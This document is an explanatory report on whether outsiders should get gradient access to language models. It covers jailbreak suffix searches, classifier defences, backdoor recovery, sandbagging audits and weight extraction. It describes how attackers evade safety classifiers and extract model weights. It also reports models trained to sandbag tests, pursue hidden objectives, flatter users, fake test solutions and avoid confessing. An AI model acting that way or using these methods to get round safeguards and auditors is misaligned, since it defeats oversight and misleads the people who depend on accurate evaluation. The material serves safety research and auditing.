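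Attackers got past a later version by scattering a harmful request through a piece of code, or by having the chatbot answer in metaphors that looked innocent on their own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. To save computation, the system first checks every conversation with a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the chatbot's activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

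The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and added 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation did. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 198,000 attempts they found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got that much detail on all eight, though experts outside the testing programme had done so against an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

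This is the strongest result for any of the four defences, but it covers a narrow set of topics, and the testers sent requests rather than using gradients. Gradient-guided search can also defeat classifiers, as the *Claudini* tests showed with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, whose weights are public.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can block a gradient-guided attack by making the gradient useless, but it leaves the model's failures in place. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes this in image classifiers for voting ballots, which were often so confident that numerical rounding turned their gradients to zero. The classifiers looked robust until the researchers attacked them with a different loss function.

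Suppose a film-review classifier gives a review a raw score of 20 for "positive". The probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e⁻²⁰), which differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1, so the loss and its gradient are 0, and HotFlip's estimate of every swap's effect is also 0. Changing "good" to "bad" might still lower the raw score to −3 and flip the label. An attacker who uses the raw score as the loss could find that swap.

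Paraphrasing hides the gradient in another way, because the paraphraser outputs whole tokens and an ordinary backward pass cannot continue through them to the attacker's text. In the test described above, the attacker got around this by first searching for the suffix and then searching for a prompt that made the paraphraser repeat it.

When an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, masking may be the cause. When He and colleagues applied their lower-compute training to Qwen2.5-3B, random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time and GCG 26%. They suggest that the random suffixes exploited a bias towards positive labels that GCG did not find, so masking is not the only explanation. Either way, a developer who tested the model only with GCG would have overestimated its robustness.

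A defence has to withstand an attacker who knows how it works and can change the loss, the position of the adversarial tokens or the whole method. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Jain and colleagues argue that this standard can be too strict. Real attackers often can't see a defence's weights, and products such as Apple's Face ID rely partly on keeping theirs secret, so a defence that only works in secret can still be worth having. But it gives a developer no reason to think that releasing gradients would be safe, because the release might remove the secrecy it depends on.

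### Why defenders need gradients

Embedding-level and activation-level training use the gradient to find the changes that the model must learn to resist. He and colleagues estimate that in activation-level training with eight attack steps, the attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computation. To reduce this, they ran the attack on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of the neurons removed from certain layers. They chose which neurons to keep by multiplying each one's activation by its gradient, much like the gradient-times-input scores used to explain a model's answers. GCG succeeded 33% of the time against a small model trained this way, compared with 95% when they removed neurons at random.

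Defenders also need gradients for testing. If GCG fails against a model, a tester with access to the internals can check whether the gradients have vanished, try another loss, or attack the embeddings directly. A tester who sees only text can't tell whether the model is robust or just resists that particular search.

Developers can do all this on their own models. Outside researchers have to develop and test defences on open models. The open models in the 2026 adversarial training studies had at most 14 billion weights, and it's uncertain how well the results carry over to much larger systems.

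### Is any defence strong enough to make gradients safe to release?

Models can't yet be defended against gradient-guided search. Adversarial training has cut GCG's success rate on some chatbots to below 10%, but those tests mostly used standard GCG, and a determined attacker would adapt the search. Gradients may add little risk for many of these models, but only because attacks without gradients already break them. For example, after embedding-level training, five attacks together succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama-3-8B, while GCG alone succeeded on 4%.

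A secret classifier may be the most promising option. A developer could release the chatbot's gradients, keep the classifier's gradients private and run every conversation through the classifier. An attacker could then search for a suffix that makes the chatbot comply, but would have no direct gradient for getting the conversation past the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues did not test their system this way. Their probe reads the chatbot's activations, so an attacker who could see them would know the probe's inputs but not how it weighs them.

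## What do safety researchers and auditors gain from gradient access?

Auditors who can compute gradients can fine-tune a model, search for inputs that cause a chosen failure, and measure how particular tokens and weights affect a behaviour. Fine-tuning has the best record so far. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, it exposed a model trained to underperform, after prompting and reading transcripts had failed. Gradient-guided searches have helped less. They can make many models produce bad output, but they rarely recover the triggers of backdoors. Tools that read activations have also had mixed results, and the best black-box tools beat them in the largest comparison.

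### The argument for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with only black-box access can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but can never try enough inputs to rule the failure out. They argue that gradient-guided search finds rare failures more reliably, and that studying a model's internals can give evidence that a failure is absent.

One of their examples is a model that panders to users' political views. A black-box auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but the model might still pander on questions the auditor didn't ask. An auditor with access to the model's activations can train a classifier on them to detect which view the user expressed. If the classifier fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. The test is less useful when the classifier succeeds, because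 a model can represent a user's politics without pandering.

Casper and colleagues also recommend attacking the activations directly, as activation-level training does. A model that withstands such an attack will probably withstand many text attacks too. If the attack succeeds, though, there may be no text that produces those activations, so the auditor may have found a failure that can't happen in use.

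Some advocates of white-box access concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, including handwritten ones, but argue that white-box searches find different failures, such as gibberish suffixes that nobody would think to try. Later evidence weakens this argument, because RAL and RAILS, which use random search without gradients, find such suffixes about as often as GCG does.

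### Finding failures without a fixed target

GCG needs an exact target text, but an auditor may know only what kind of output to look for, such as an insult in reply to a polite question. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, designed ARCA to search for the prompt and the output together. The auditor writes a function φ(x, o) that is high when prompt x and output o form the kind of failure in question. ARCA then looks for the pair that maximises

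φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The second term rewards outputs that the model is likely to produce, and λ sets its weight. Suppose λ is 1. A shocking output with φ = 5 and a probability of 0.001 scores 5 − 6.9 = −1.9. A milder one with φ = 3 and a probability of 0.5 scores higher under ARCA's objective, at 3 − 0.7 = 2.3.

ARCA changes one token at a time, first in the prompt and then in the output. For a prompt token, it shortlists replacements using a first-order estimate of their scores from the gradient. For an output token, one forward pass gives the exact probability of every candidate, so ARCA needs the gradient only to estimate how each candidate would affect the rest of the score. It then computes the exact score for each shortlisted token and keeps the best. The search succeeds when the model answers prompt x with output o and φ is above a set threshold.

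*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compares ARCA with other search methods on a task from a 2023 contest. The task was to make a model with 1.4 billion weights output given strings, and results were scored from 0 to 1 by how closely the output matched. ARCA scored 0.358, standard GCG 0.068, and the winning team's version of GCG 0.987, so how a team ran the search mattered more than which of the two methods it chose. Because the contest supplied the target strings, it did not test whether ARCA can find outputs that nobody has specified, which is the main reason for an auditor to use it.

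An auditor with many failures to check has to repeat a gradient-guided search for each one. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples the model's output once and reuses the samples for every behaviour of interest, with no backward pass. The method beat GCG on some tasks and did no better or worse on others. It was tested only on small transformers trained on artificial sequences, where the theory behind it holds almost exactly.

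### Measuring memorised text

The same search can test whether a model has memorised a passage, such as a page of a copyrighted book. The auditor looks for the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce the passage word for word. If a 5-token prompt produces a 50-token passage, the model must have stored most of it, unless the passage is very predictable, like a list of numbers in order. If the shortest prompt has 60 tokens, the prompt may be supplying the information.

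Comparing the lengths matters because a search can also find prompts that make a model output text it has never seen, as GCG did for most of Zou and colleagues' exact strings on Vicuna. A failed search is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized a text, since the search may have missed a shorter prompt.

### Recovering hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour could run GCG with that behaviour as the target and hope that the search returns the trigger.

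The 2023 contest tested this idea. Its organisers trained 1,000 triggers into the model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received the model, all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. The winning GCG entry found inputs that produced the target strings almost every time, but these inputs scored only 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17.

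Maloyan and colleagues explain that a model has many unintended triggers as well as the planted ones. When they started a search from a planted trigger, it could usually find a nearby string that produced the target more strongly, so searching for the strongest trigger would not reliably lead to the planted one. Simple evolutionary searches could also force the targets without using gradients. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same results as a reason to doubt that such methods are suitable for reliable audits.

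In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The auditor had the weights and knew what behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean copy of the model. Gradient-guided searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead returned ordinary jailbreak suffixes.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each token into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but the test was easy because the list always contained the trigger and the researchers knew where in the prompt to put it. Trying every pair of 24,000 tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates.

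The ranking also fails when a model is easy to jailbreak. One backdoored Qwen model complied with harmful requests so readily that its real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues note that an auditor should be suspicious of such a model even without finding the trigger.

Gradients were more useful for sorting the candidates than for finding them. Let B measure how strongly the model's activations point in the refusal direction, θ the weights in its last few layers, and x the input. The researchers computed

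M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. They summarised it by σ₁, the largest such effect that an input change of fixed size can have, and compared its value with and without each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

If σ₁ is 10 for the plain request and 5 with the candidate added, ρ is 0.5. A low ratio suggests that the token makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism altogether. Keeping only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreak tokens and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The paper describes the method with a cut-off of 0.70, so the researchers may have adjusted the cut-off to fit these models. If the result holds up on new models, gradients have a use here that output probabilities can't serve.

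Some backdoors have no single trigger to recover. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to several phrases for Joe Biden, and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama". Another backdoor needed no special token and made models write negatively about a named person whenever that person came up.

Trigger recovery has worked better on models that classify text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, report reliably recovering planted phrases by building them one token at a time, without using gradients to search the inputs. They used activations to screen out words the model naturally associates with a class, such as "awful" with negative reviews. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a token-by-token search. The older universal trigger search recovered a one-token trigger from some models but did much worse on a three-token phrase.

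Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but computes no gradients. It prompts the model with the markers that format its chats, which can make the model repeat memorised training text, including the examples that installed the backdoor. It ranks fragments of that text by signs of a trigger, such as an unusual attention pattern. Microsoft reports good results on models with up to 14 billion weights, mainly for backdoors with a fixed output.

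The approach depends on the poisoned examples appearing in the samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a backdoor triggered by a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 samples was related to the trigger. A score based on activations ranked that sample second, but the samples ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

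### Writing text that activates a feature

Interpretability researchers usually study a feature by running the model on a large collection of text and listing the passages that activate it most. The list can mislead if two properties often occur together. If every top passage is about cooking and written in French, for instance, the researcher can't tell whether the feature responds to the subject or the language. A gradient-guided search can construct new text that separates the two.

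GCG tends to return gibberish for this task. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), a 2024 extension of GCG that Cardoso and colleagues describe, tries to make the text more readable by maximising

f(t) − λH(t)

Here f(t) is the feature's activation on text t, and H(t) is the log perplexity, which filters also use to catch adversarial suffixes. Suppose a garbled text has an activation of 10 and a log perplexity of 8, while a fluent one has 7 and 3. The garbled text scores higher when λ = 0.1 (9.2 to 6.7), and the fluent one scores higher when λ = 1 (4 to 2). EPO keeps several texts at once, each with a different λ, so the researcher gets texts ranging from fluent to strongly activating.

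ContextBench, a 2025 benchmark for such methods, includes 102 features from Gemma 2 2B. They differ in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether the activation is concentrated on single tokens. The ContextBench paper also extends EPO in two ways. One version prompts a language model for variations on the current text. The other keeps the most activating tokens and uses a text-generating diffusion model to rewrite the words around them.

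In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, EPO did no better than the gradient-free search BEAST, reaching the higher activation on 49.8% of features. GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. The comparison disadvantaged EPO because it ignored fluency and let GCG make six independent attempts. But fluency may matter less than EPO's designers assumed. When three people rated how clearly the texts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to, adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no clear difference to the ratings. GCG's texts with higher activations were usually easier to interpret.

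A researcher needs activations for any of these searches, because the score is an activation. Gradients are optional, but the hybrid search described earlier, which uses them, did best.

### When auditors examine the same models

Several teams have run auditing games to learn what an auditor would find in practice, which studies of single methods don't show. In these games, one group trains models with hidden behaviours and another tries to detect them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its training rewards. That result alone doesn't show whether the teams succeeded because of gradients, activations or training data.

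*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of access. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed on tests unless the input contained a secret password. The auditors had the weights throughout, but for the first 160 person-hours the rules barred them from training the models or using gradients, so they relied on transcripts, prompts and probes of the activations. For 80 more hours, they could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the auditors' estimates of the probability that each model was underperforming.

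| Model | What the red team had done | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to underperform on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to underperform on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

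The auditors judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They probably exaggerated their estimates, because the rules required high confidence to win. They had recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy, but changed their minds after training it on a single correct answer to a test question sharply raised its scores.

Later analysis showed that the same method would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points on the test where it underperformed, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. The method also produced false leads. One correct example raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, although Baobab was harmless.

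In the first phase, a probe trained to detect deception from activations had given Cedar high scores on many tests, but the auditors didn't trust the probe enough to act on those scores. They had some reason for doubt, since the same kind of probe reacted to Baobab's double negatives.

Fine-tuning computes gradients for the weights, so an interface that returned only token gradients would not have helped here. An auditor can fine-tune a model without seeing any gradients. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface while the weights stayed on the company's servers.

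Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audits many times. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

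| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
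| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, although they aren't available in an ordinary chat window. The five white-box tools read or changed activations, and none of the 13 set-ups used token gradients. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing.

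White-box tools helped with some behaviours. Chatting alone exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits. A tool that breaks activations into readable features raised this to 8, because it showed features related to regulation and the auditing agent asked about them. But two of the black-box tools reached 15. For another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped. Having the model write the user's messages exposed this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model.

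The agent often failed to use good evidence. In two-thirds of the audits where it could have the model continue raw text without a helper model, it never used the tool. In another case, the feature tool pointed to the format of programming problems, which was related to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to pass tests. The agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. Pushing activations towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating those faults.

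The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and a more capable auditor might make better use of internal tools. The audited models may also have been unusually easy targets for those tools. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model in one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training could be more spread out.

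## How risky is it to give outsiders gradient access, and what limits the risk?

Gradients that help an auditor test a model can also help an attacker break it or a competitor copy it. How much they add depends on what those people could already do without them. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit model explanations, including gradients. They define the added leakage as

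M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M is the success of attack A, o is the model's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries allowed. Suppose an attack works on 50% of requests when the attacker sees only probabilities, and on 53% when they also see gradients. Access to gradients then accounts for only 3 percentage points of the 53% risk.

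Attackers can already read about GCG and run it on any open model. A closed model may be worth attacking because it is more capable, but suffixes found on open models mostly fail on recent closed ones, so access to the closed model's own loss or gradients could help an attacker. The owner could also lose the secrecy of the model's weights and design, which an open model's owner has already given up.

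| What the outsider receives | What an attacker gains beyond open models | What the owner could lose | Can the owner withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | The exact loss on this model, which is enough for a random search | Working suffixes, the width of the model, its last layer | Yes, but the attacker keeps what they have learned |
| Gradients through an interface | A better shortlist of swaps | The same, plus faster imitation and clues about the training data | Yes, with the same limit |
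| Activations through an interface | A view of how the model represents refusal, and of what activation-based safety probes read | The weights of individual layers, if the interface returns enough raw values | Yes, with the same limit |
| Full weights | Unlimited private searches, and training that removes refusals | The whole model | No |

Text-only access to a model without refusal training can be more dangerous than gradient access to the ordinary version. Evaluators sometimes get such a model, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that a malicious evaluator could simply ask it for help with a cyberattack. With gradients for the ordinary version, they would first have to find a suffix that made the model comply.

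### What probabilities give away

A language model's last layer multiplies the final activations by a matrix to get a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and software turns these scores into probabilities. There are far fewer activations than tokens in the vocabulary, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

A model with two final activations and a vocabulary of four tokens produces four scores for each prompt. If two prompts produce the scores (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1), the scores for every other prompt must be a mixture of those two lists. For example, (2, 3, 5, 1) is twice the first list plus three times the second. An attacker who sends many prompts and never sees scores outside this pattern can infer that the model has two final activations.

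Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this pattern against commercial models. For less than $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a transformation that cannot be determined from the outputs. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000.

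The last layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 3.1 405B, a last layer with the same dimensions as the embedding matrix would hold about 2.1 billion of the 405 billion weights, or 0.5%. But developers often keep even a model's width secret, and nobody had previously extracted weights from a production language model.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Restricting the probabilities that an interface returns can also obstruct suffix searches. Since random search with the exact loss works about as well as the gradient-based GCG, an owner who already returns full probabilities already faces most of the risk of suffix attacks that gradient access would bring.

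### What gradients give away

A single gradient query can reveal every weight in a very simple model. Suppose a classifier scores a film review by multiplying the number of times "good" appears by 2 and the number of times "bad" appears by −3, then adding the results. The gradient of the score with respect to the two counts is (2, −3), which matches the model's two weights.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this idea to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. For example, in a network that computes 2·max(x₁, 0) + 5·max(x₂, 0), only the first unit is active at the point (1, −1), so the gradient is (2, 0). At (1, 1) both are active and the gradient is (2, 5). The difference, (0, 5), is the second unit's contribution. An attacker can recover the units one at a time by looking for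 places where the gradient changes.

With h hidden units and d inputs, this takes on the order of h log h gradient queries, versus at least dh queries that return only the model's output. For 100 hidden units and 784 inputs, that is roughly 460 gradient queries versus 78,400 output queries, ignoring constant factors. The researchers also trained imitations of larger image classifiers. According to Oksuz and colleagues, an imitation of one handwritten-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for labels. They conclude that an interface can hide every weight and still be nearly as useful to a copier as white-box access.

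Large language models are much harder to copy exactly. Carlini and colleagues explain that the earlier methods fail on these models because they take tokens as input, contain parts such as attention that the methods can't handle, are orders of magnitude larger, and return numbers of limited precision. If an interface returned gradients, the attacker would no longer have to estimate them, which would remove the token obstacle but leave the others.

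Extraction research has since made progress on attention. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) describes an attack that recovers working equivalents of the weights in a complete transformer block from outputs alone. However, the attacker knows the architecture, and the model lacks positional encoding, the component that normally represents token order. The attack also covers only one block, while large language models have dozens.

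By a rough estimate, an outsider would need at least 1.2 million gradient queries with 20-token inputs to copy Llama 3.1 405B exactly. The gradient at each input position contains 16,384 independent numbers, one for each number in the embedding, so a 20-token input yields 327,680 numbers, while the model has 405 billion weights. The scores for the roughly 128,000 vocabulary tokens are computed from these same numbers, so they add no information for someone who knows the embeddings. With 1,000-token inputs, the minimum falls to about 25,000 queries. The real number would probably be much higher, because no known method could turn the gradients into weights at this scale.

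A competitor may be satisfied with an imitation, which needs far less information. Competitors can already train one on a closed model's text replies, so the question is how much gradients would speed this up. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on an image classifier that used gradients to reach 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a method without gradients used 20 million. The reduction could be quite different for a language model.

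Gradients can also help someone work out whether a particular record was in the training data. This matters most for models trained on private material, such as medical notes.

### Activations and full weights

Raw activations from either side of a layer can reveal its weights. Suppose a unit multiplies its two inputs by unknown weights and adds the results. If the inputs (1, 1) give 5 and (1, 2) give 8, the weights must be 2 and 3. The same method works for a layer with thousands of inputs, but it needs thousands of observations.

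Shuffling the activations before revealing them may not prevent this. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) shows that an attacker can still recover working weights. The attack targets a scheme for running a model without exposing it, but an audit interface that returned raw activations could have a similar weakness.

Keeping all weights on the server is therefore not enough to protect them. It can also be stricter than necessary, since Casper and colleagues note that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be a serious risk. They warn that certain combinations of weights and activations may allow reconstruction, and suggest a process for developers to contest particular requests. An interface can reduce the risk by returning a summary, such as whether a probe found signs of deception, instead of the activations.

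Someone with the full weights can copy them and use them without limits or logs. They may not need an adversarial suffix, because fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals. Fine-tuning through an interface carries some of the same risk, although the modified model stays on the owner's servers, where the owner can monitor or delete it. This form of access has also helped auditors most, so an owner who offers token gradients but forbids fine-tuning may be withholding the more useful tool.

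### Publishing attacks and the tools to run them

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues disclosed their extraction attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting its weights and deleted the data afterwards. Disclosure works well when a developer can fix the flaw by changing an interface. It helps less against a general search method such as GCG, because blocking one suffix does not stop the search from finding another.

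The toolkit that Ben-Tov and Sharif released came with more than 40 ready-made recipes, most of them reproductions of published methods. Each recipe runs with a few lines of code, which saves time for attackers as well as defenders. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that defenders have been testing against outdated attacks because the available code is scattered and incompatible, and that this creates a false sense of security.

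Published methods can also be used to develop better ones. In *Claudini*, coding agents built stronger searches when they had a library of published attacks than when they started with GCG alone. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) bases its attack on earlier interpretability research into how models represent refusal.

*Claudini* also argues for open publication, on the grounds that secrecy would mostly help attackers who could find the existing vulnerabilities on their own, while publication helps people building defences. It adds that the potential for serious misuse is limited because the methods require the target's gradients. This limit weakens as more developers offer gradient access. A developer considering such access should therefore assume that users can run the best published attack, and test the model against that attack before granting it.

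### Remote interfaces, limits and logs

Casper and colleagues describe a remote interface that first gives auditors full access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors develop their tests on these, then submit the finished code to run on the real system. The owner can inspect the code before it runs, but this process slows down an auditor whose next test depends on the last result.

A cap on data leaving the server makes direct theft much harder. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes. If an auditor's connection could carry at most one gigabyte a day, copying the file would take more than two years. The cap also slows extraction from gradients, which requires many numbers to leave the server, but it does almost nothing to prevent suffix searches. One GCG run typically needs only a few hundred backward passes, and the owner could run the loss queries on the server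 and return a single short suffix.

Owners can check the logs for suspicious patterns. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query in an extraction attack may look plausible by itself, while signs of the attack build up over many requests. A log of only the latest query would miss them. Suffix searches look the same whoever runs them, so the owner has to compare the target text with what the auditor agreed to test.

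Adding noise to the results is a less dependable safeguard. In one image-classifier study that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, adding simple noise to the explanations changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. They also warn that disabling an explanation service may not stop an attacker who can build similar explanations from ordinary outputs, and that explanations saved in a report can leak later. An audit's stored results therefore need protection too.

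Many security failures would involve no malicious auditor. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists threats to remote audits that range from an accidentally published access key to espionage by a state. Its safeguards include isolated networks, role-based permissions, and logs that nobody can alter undetected. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* adds temporary accounts that expire automatically. These measures would limit the damage from a stolen password, but a state that broke into the developer's servers could bypass the audit interface.

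### Company premises and secure enclaves

Auditors can instead work on a machine at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues expect on-site work to be more flexible than a remote interface while keeping the risk of a leak low. They compare the arrangement to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

Tlaie and Farrell also prefer on-site work, but consider it impractical as a general requirement for now. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments may see foreign inspectors as a threat to sovereignty or as possible spies. They propose voluntary visits in the meantime. A guarded room can stop an auditor from taking out 810 gigabytes of weights, but the auditor could still memorise a 20-token attack suffix or write it down.

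A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs code and holds data without letting the machine's operator see either. A developer could place the model inside one on an evaluator's machine, or an evaluator could use one to keep test questions secret from the developer. Tlaie and Farrell consider enclaves the most promising way to protect the inputs to an audit, but wrote in March 2025 that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. Skilled attackers can sometimes infer an enclave's contents from its timing or power use.

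Enclaves protect a computation while it runs, but they don't make its output safe to release. A raw gradient that leaves an enclave is as useful to an attacker as one from an ordinary server. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, has the same limit. Tlaie and Farrell also say it is far from ready for modern language models.

### Vetting, contracts and legal protection

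Developers can check evaluators' backgrounds, train them in handling secrets, and make them sign non-disclosure agreements. Developers can also use what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a clean team, whose members see confidential information but have no part in competitive decisions at their own organisation. Financial auditors work under similar rules. In the United States, the law requires them to be independent of the companies they examine, and a regulator can punish them for misusing what they learn.

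Contracts deter leaks by people who have something to lose, and they provide compensation afterwards, but they cannot recover published weights. An agreement that bars an evaluator from revealing trade secrets might also prevent them from reporting a dangerous flaw. Tlaie and Farrell say that confidentiality terms should not come at the expense of whistleblower protection.

Researchers who work outside a formal audit need protection from account bans and legal claims. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to extract part of its models. A researcher who did the same without permission might lose their account or face a legal claim, even if they reported the flaw responsibly. Developers would reduce that risk by promising not to act against researchers who follow agreed disclosure rules. The promise would need to limit what researchers may extract and how long they may keep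 it, because otherwise a competitor could present theft as research.

### An audit that needs gradients but not weights

Suppose an auditor suspects someone has planted a backdoor that makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. The auditor has 30 candidate trigger tokens that all seem to weaken refusals. Some may be ordinary jailbreak tokens, and one may be the trigger. Hughes and colleagues' test can help separate them, but it uses gradients, so access to output probabilities would not be enough.

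The test gives each candidate token a ratio, which is low when the token seems to bypass the model's refusal mechanism. That study used a cut-off of 0.80, so the auditor would keep a candidate with a ratio of 0.6 for further tests and drop one at 0.95.

The audit could run as follows:

1. The auditor writes the test and checks it on an open model with a known backdoor.
2. The developer reviews the code, mainly to make sure that it returns only the 30 ratios.
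3. The server computes the gradients on the real model, calculates the ratios and deletes the gradients.
4. The auditor receives the ratios and a signed record of the model version and code that produced them.
5. The auditor tests the remaining candidates with ordinary requests, and the developer closes the account at the end of the agreed period.

Thirty ratios reveal very little about the weights, whereas one raw gradient for a 20-token input to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B contains 327,680 independent numbers. The ratios would also be of little use in a suffix search, but an attacker could learn something by submitting thousands of candidates, so the interface would still need to limit the number of submissions.

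The auditor has to trust that the server ran the right code on the right model. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights could help, if the developer later showed that the released model matched it. The arrangement also works only because the auditor knew in advance which calculation to request. Someone exploring an unfamiliar failure would need to see more, and the developer would have to review each new request.

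### What laws and agreements cover in late 2026

The European Commission enforces the European Union's AI Act rules for general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers, which include requesting access to models, apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers do not give independent researchers a right of access.

The safety and security chapter of the accompanying *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with outside evaluators. Developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. As Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises it, signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe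 or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

The code's examples of adequate access include activations, gradients and output scores, as well as versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. But these are only examples, and it's unclear when a developer would have to provide gradients. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the code accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes as appropriate. The paper matches these to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. On that reading, a developer could often comply without giving evaluators access to gradients.

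Outside testers also have limited time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week is enough to run existing tests, but probably too short to develop a gradient-based method for an unfamiliar model.

The British and American government institutes have had deeper access to models before release, which depends on their agreements with each developer. This access may include output probabilities or activations, but does not necessarily include gradients.

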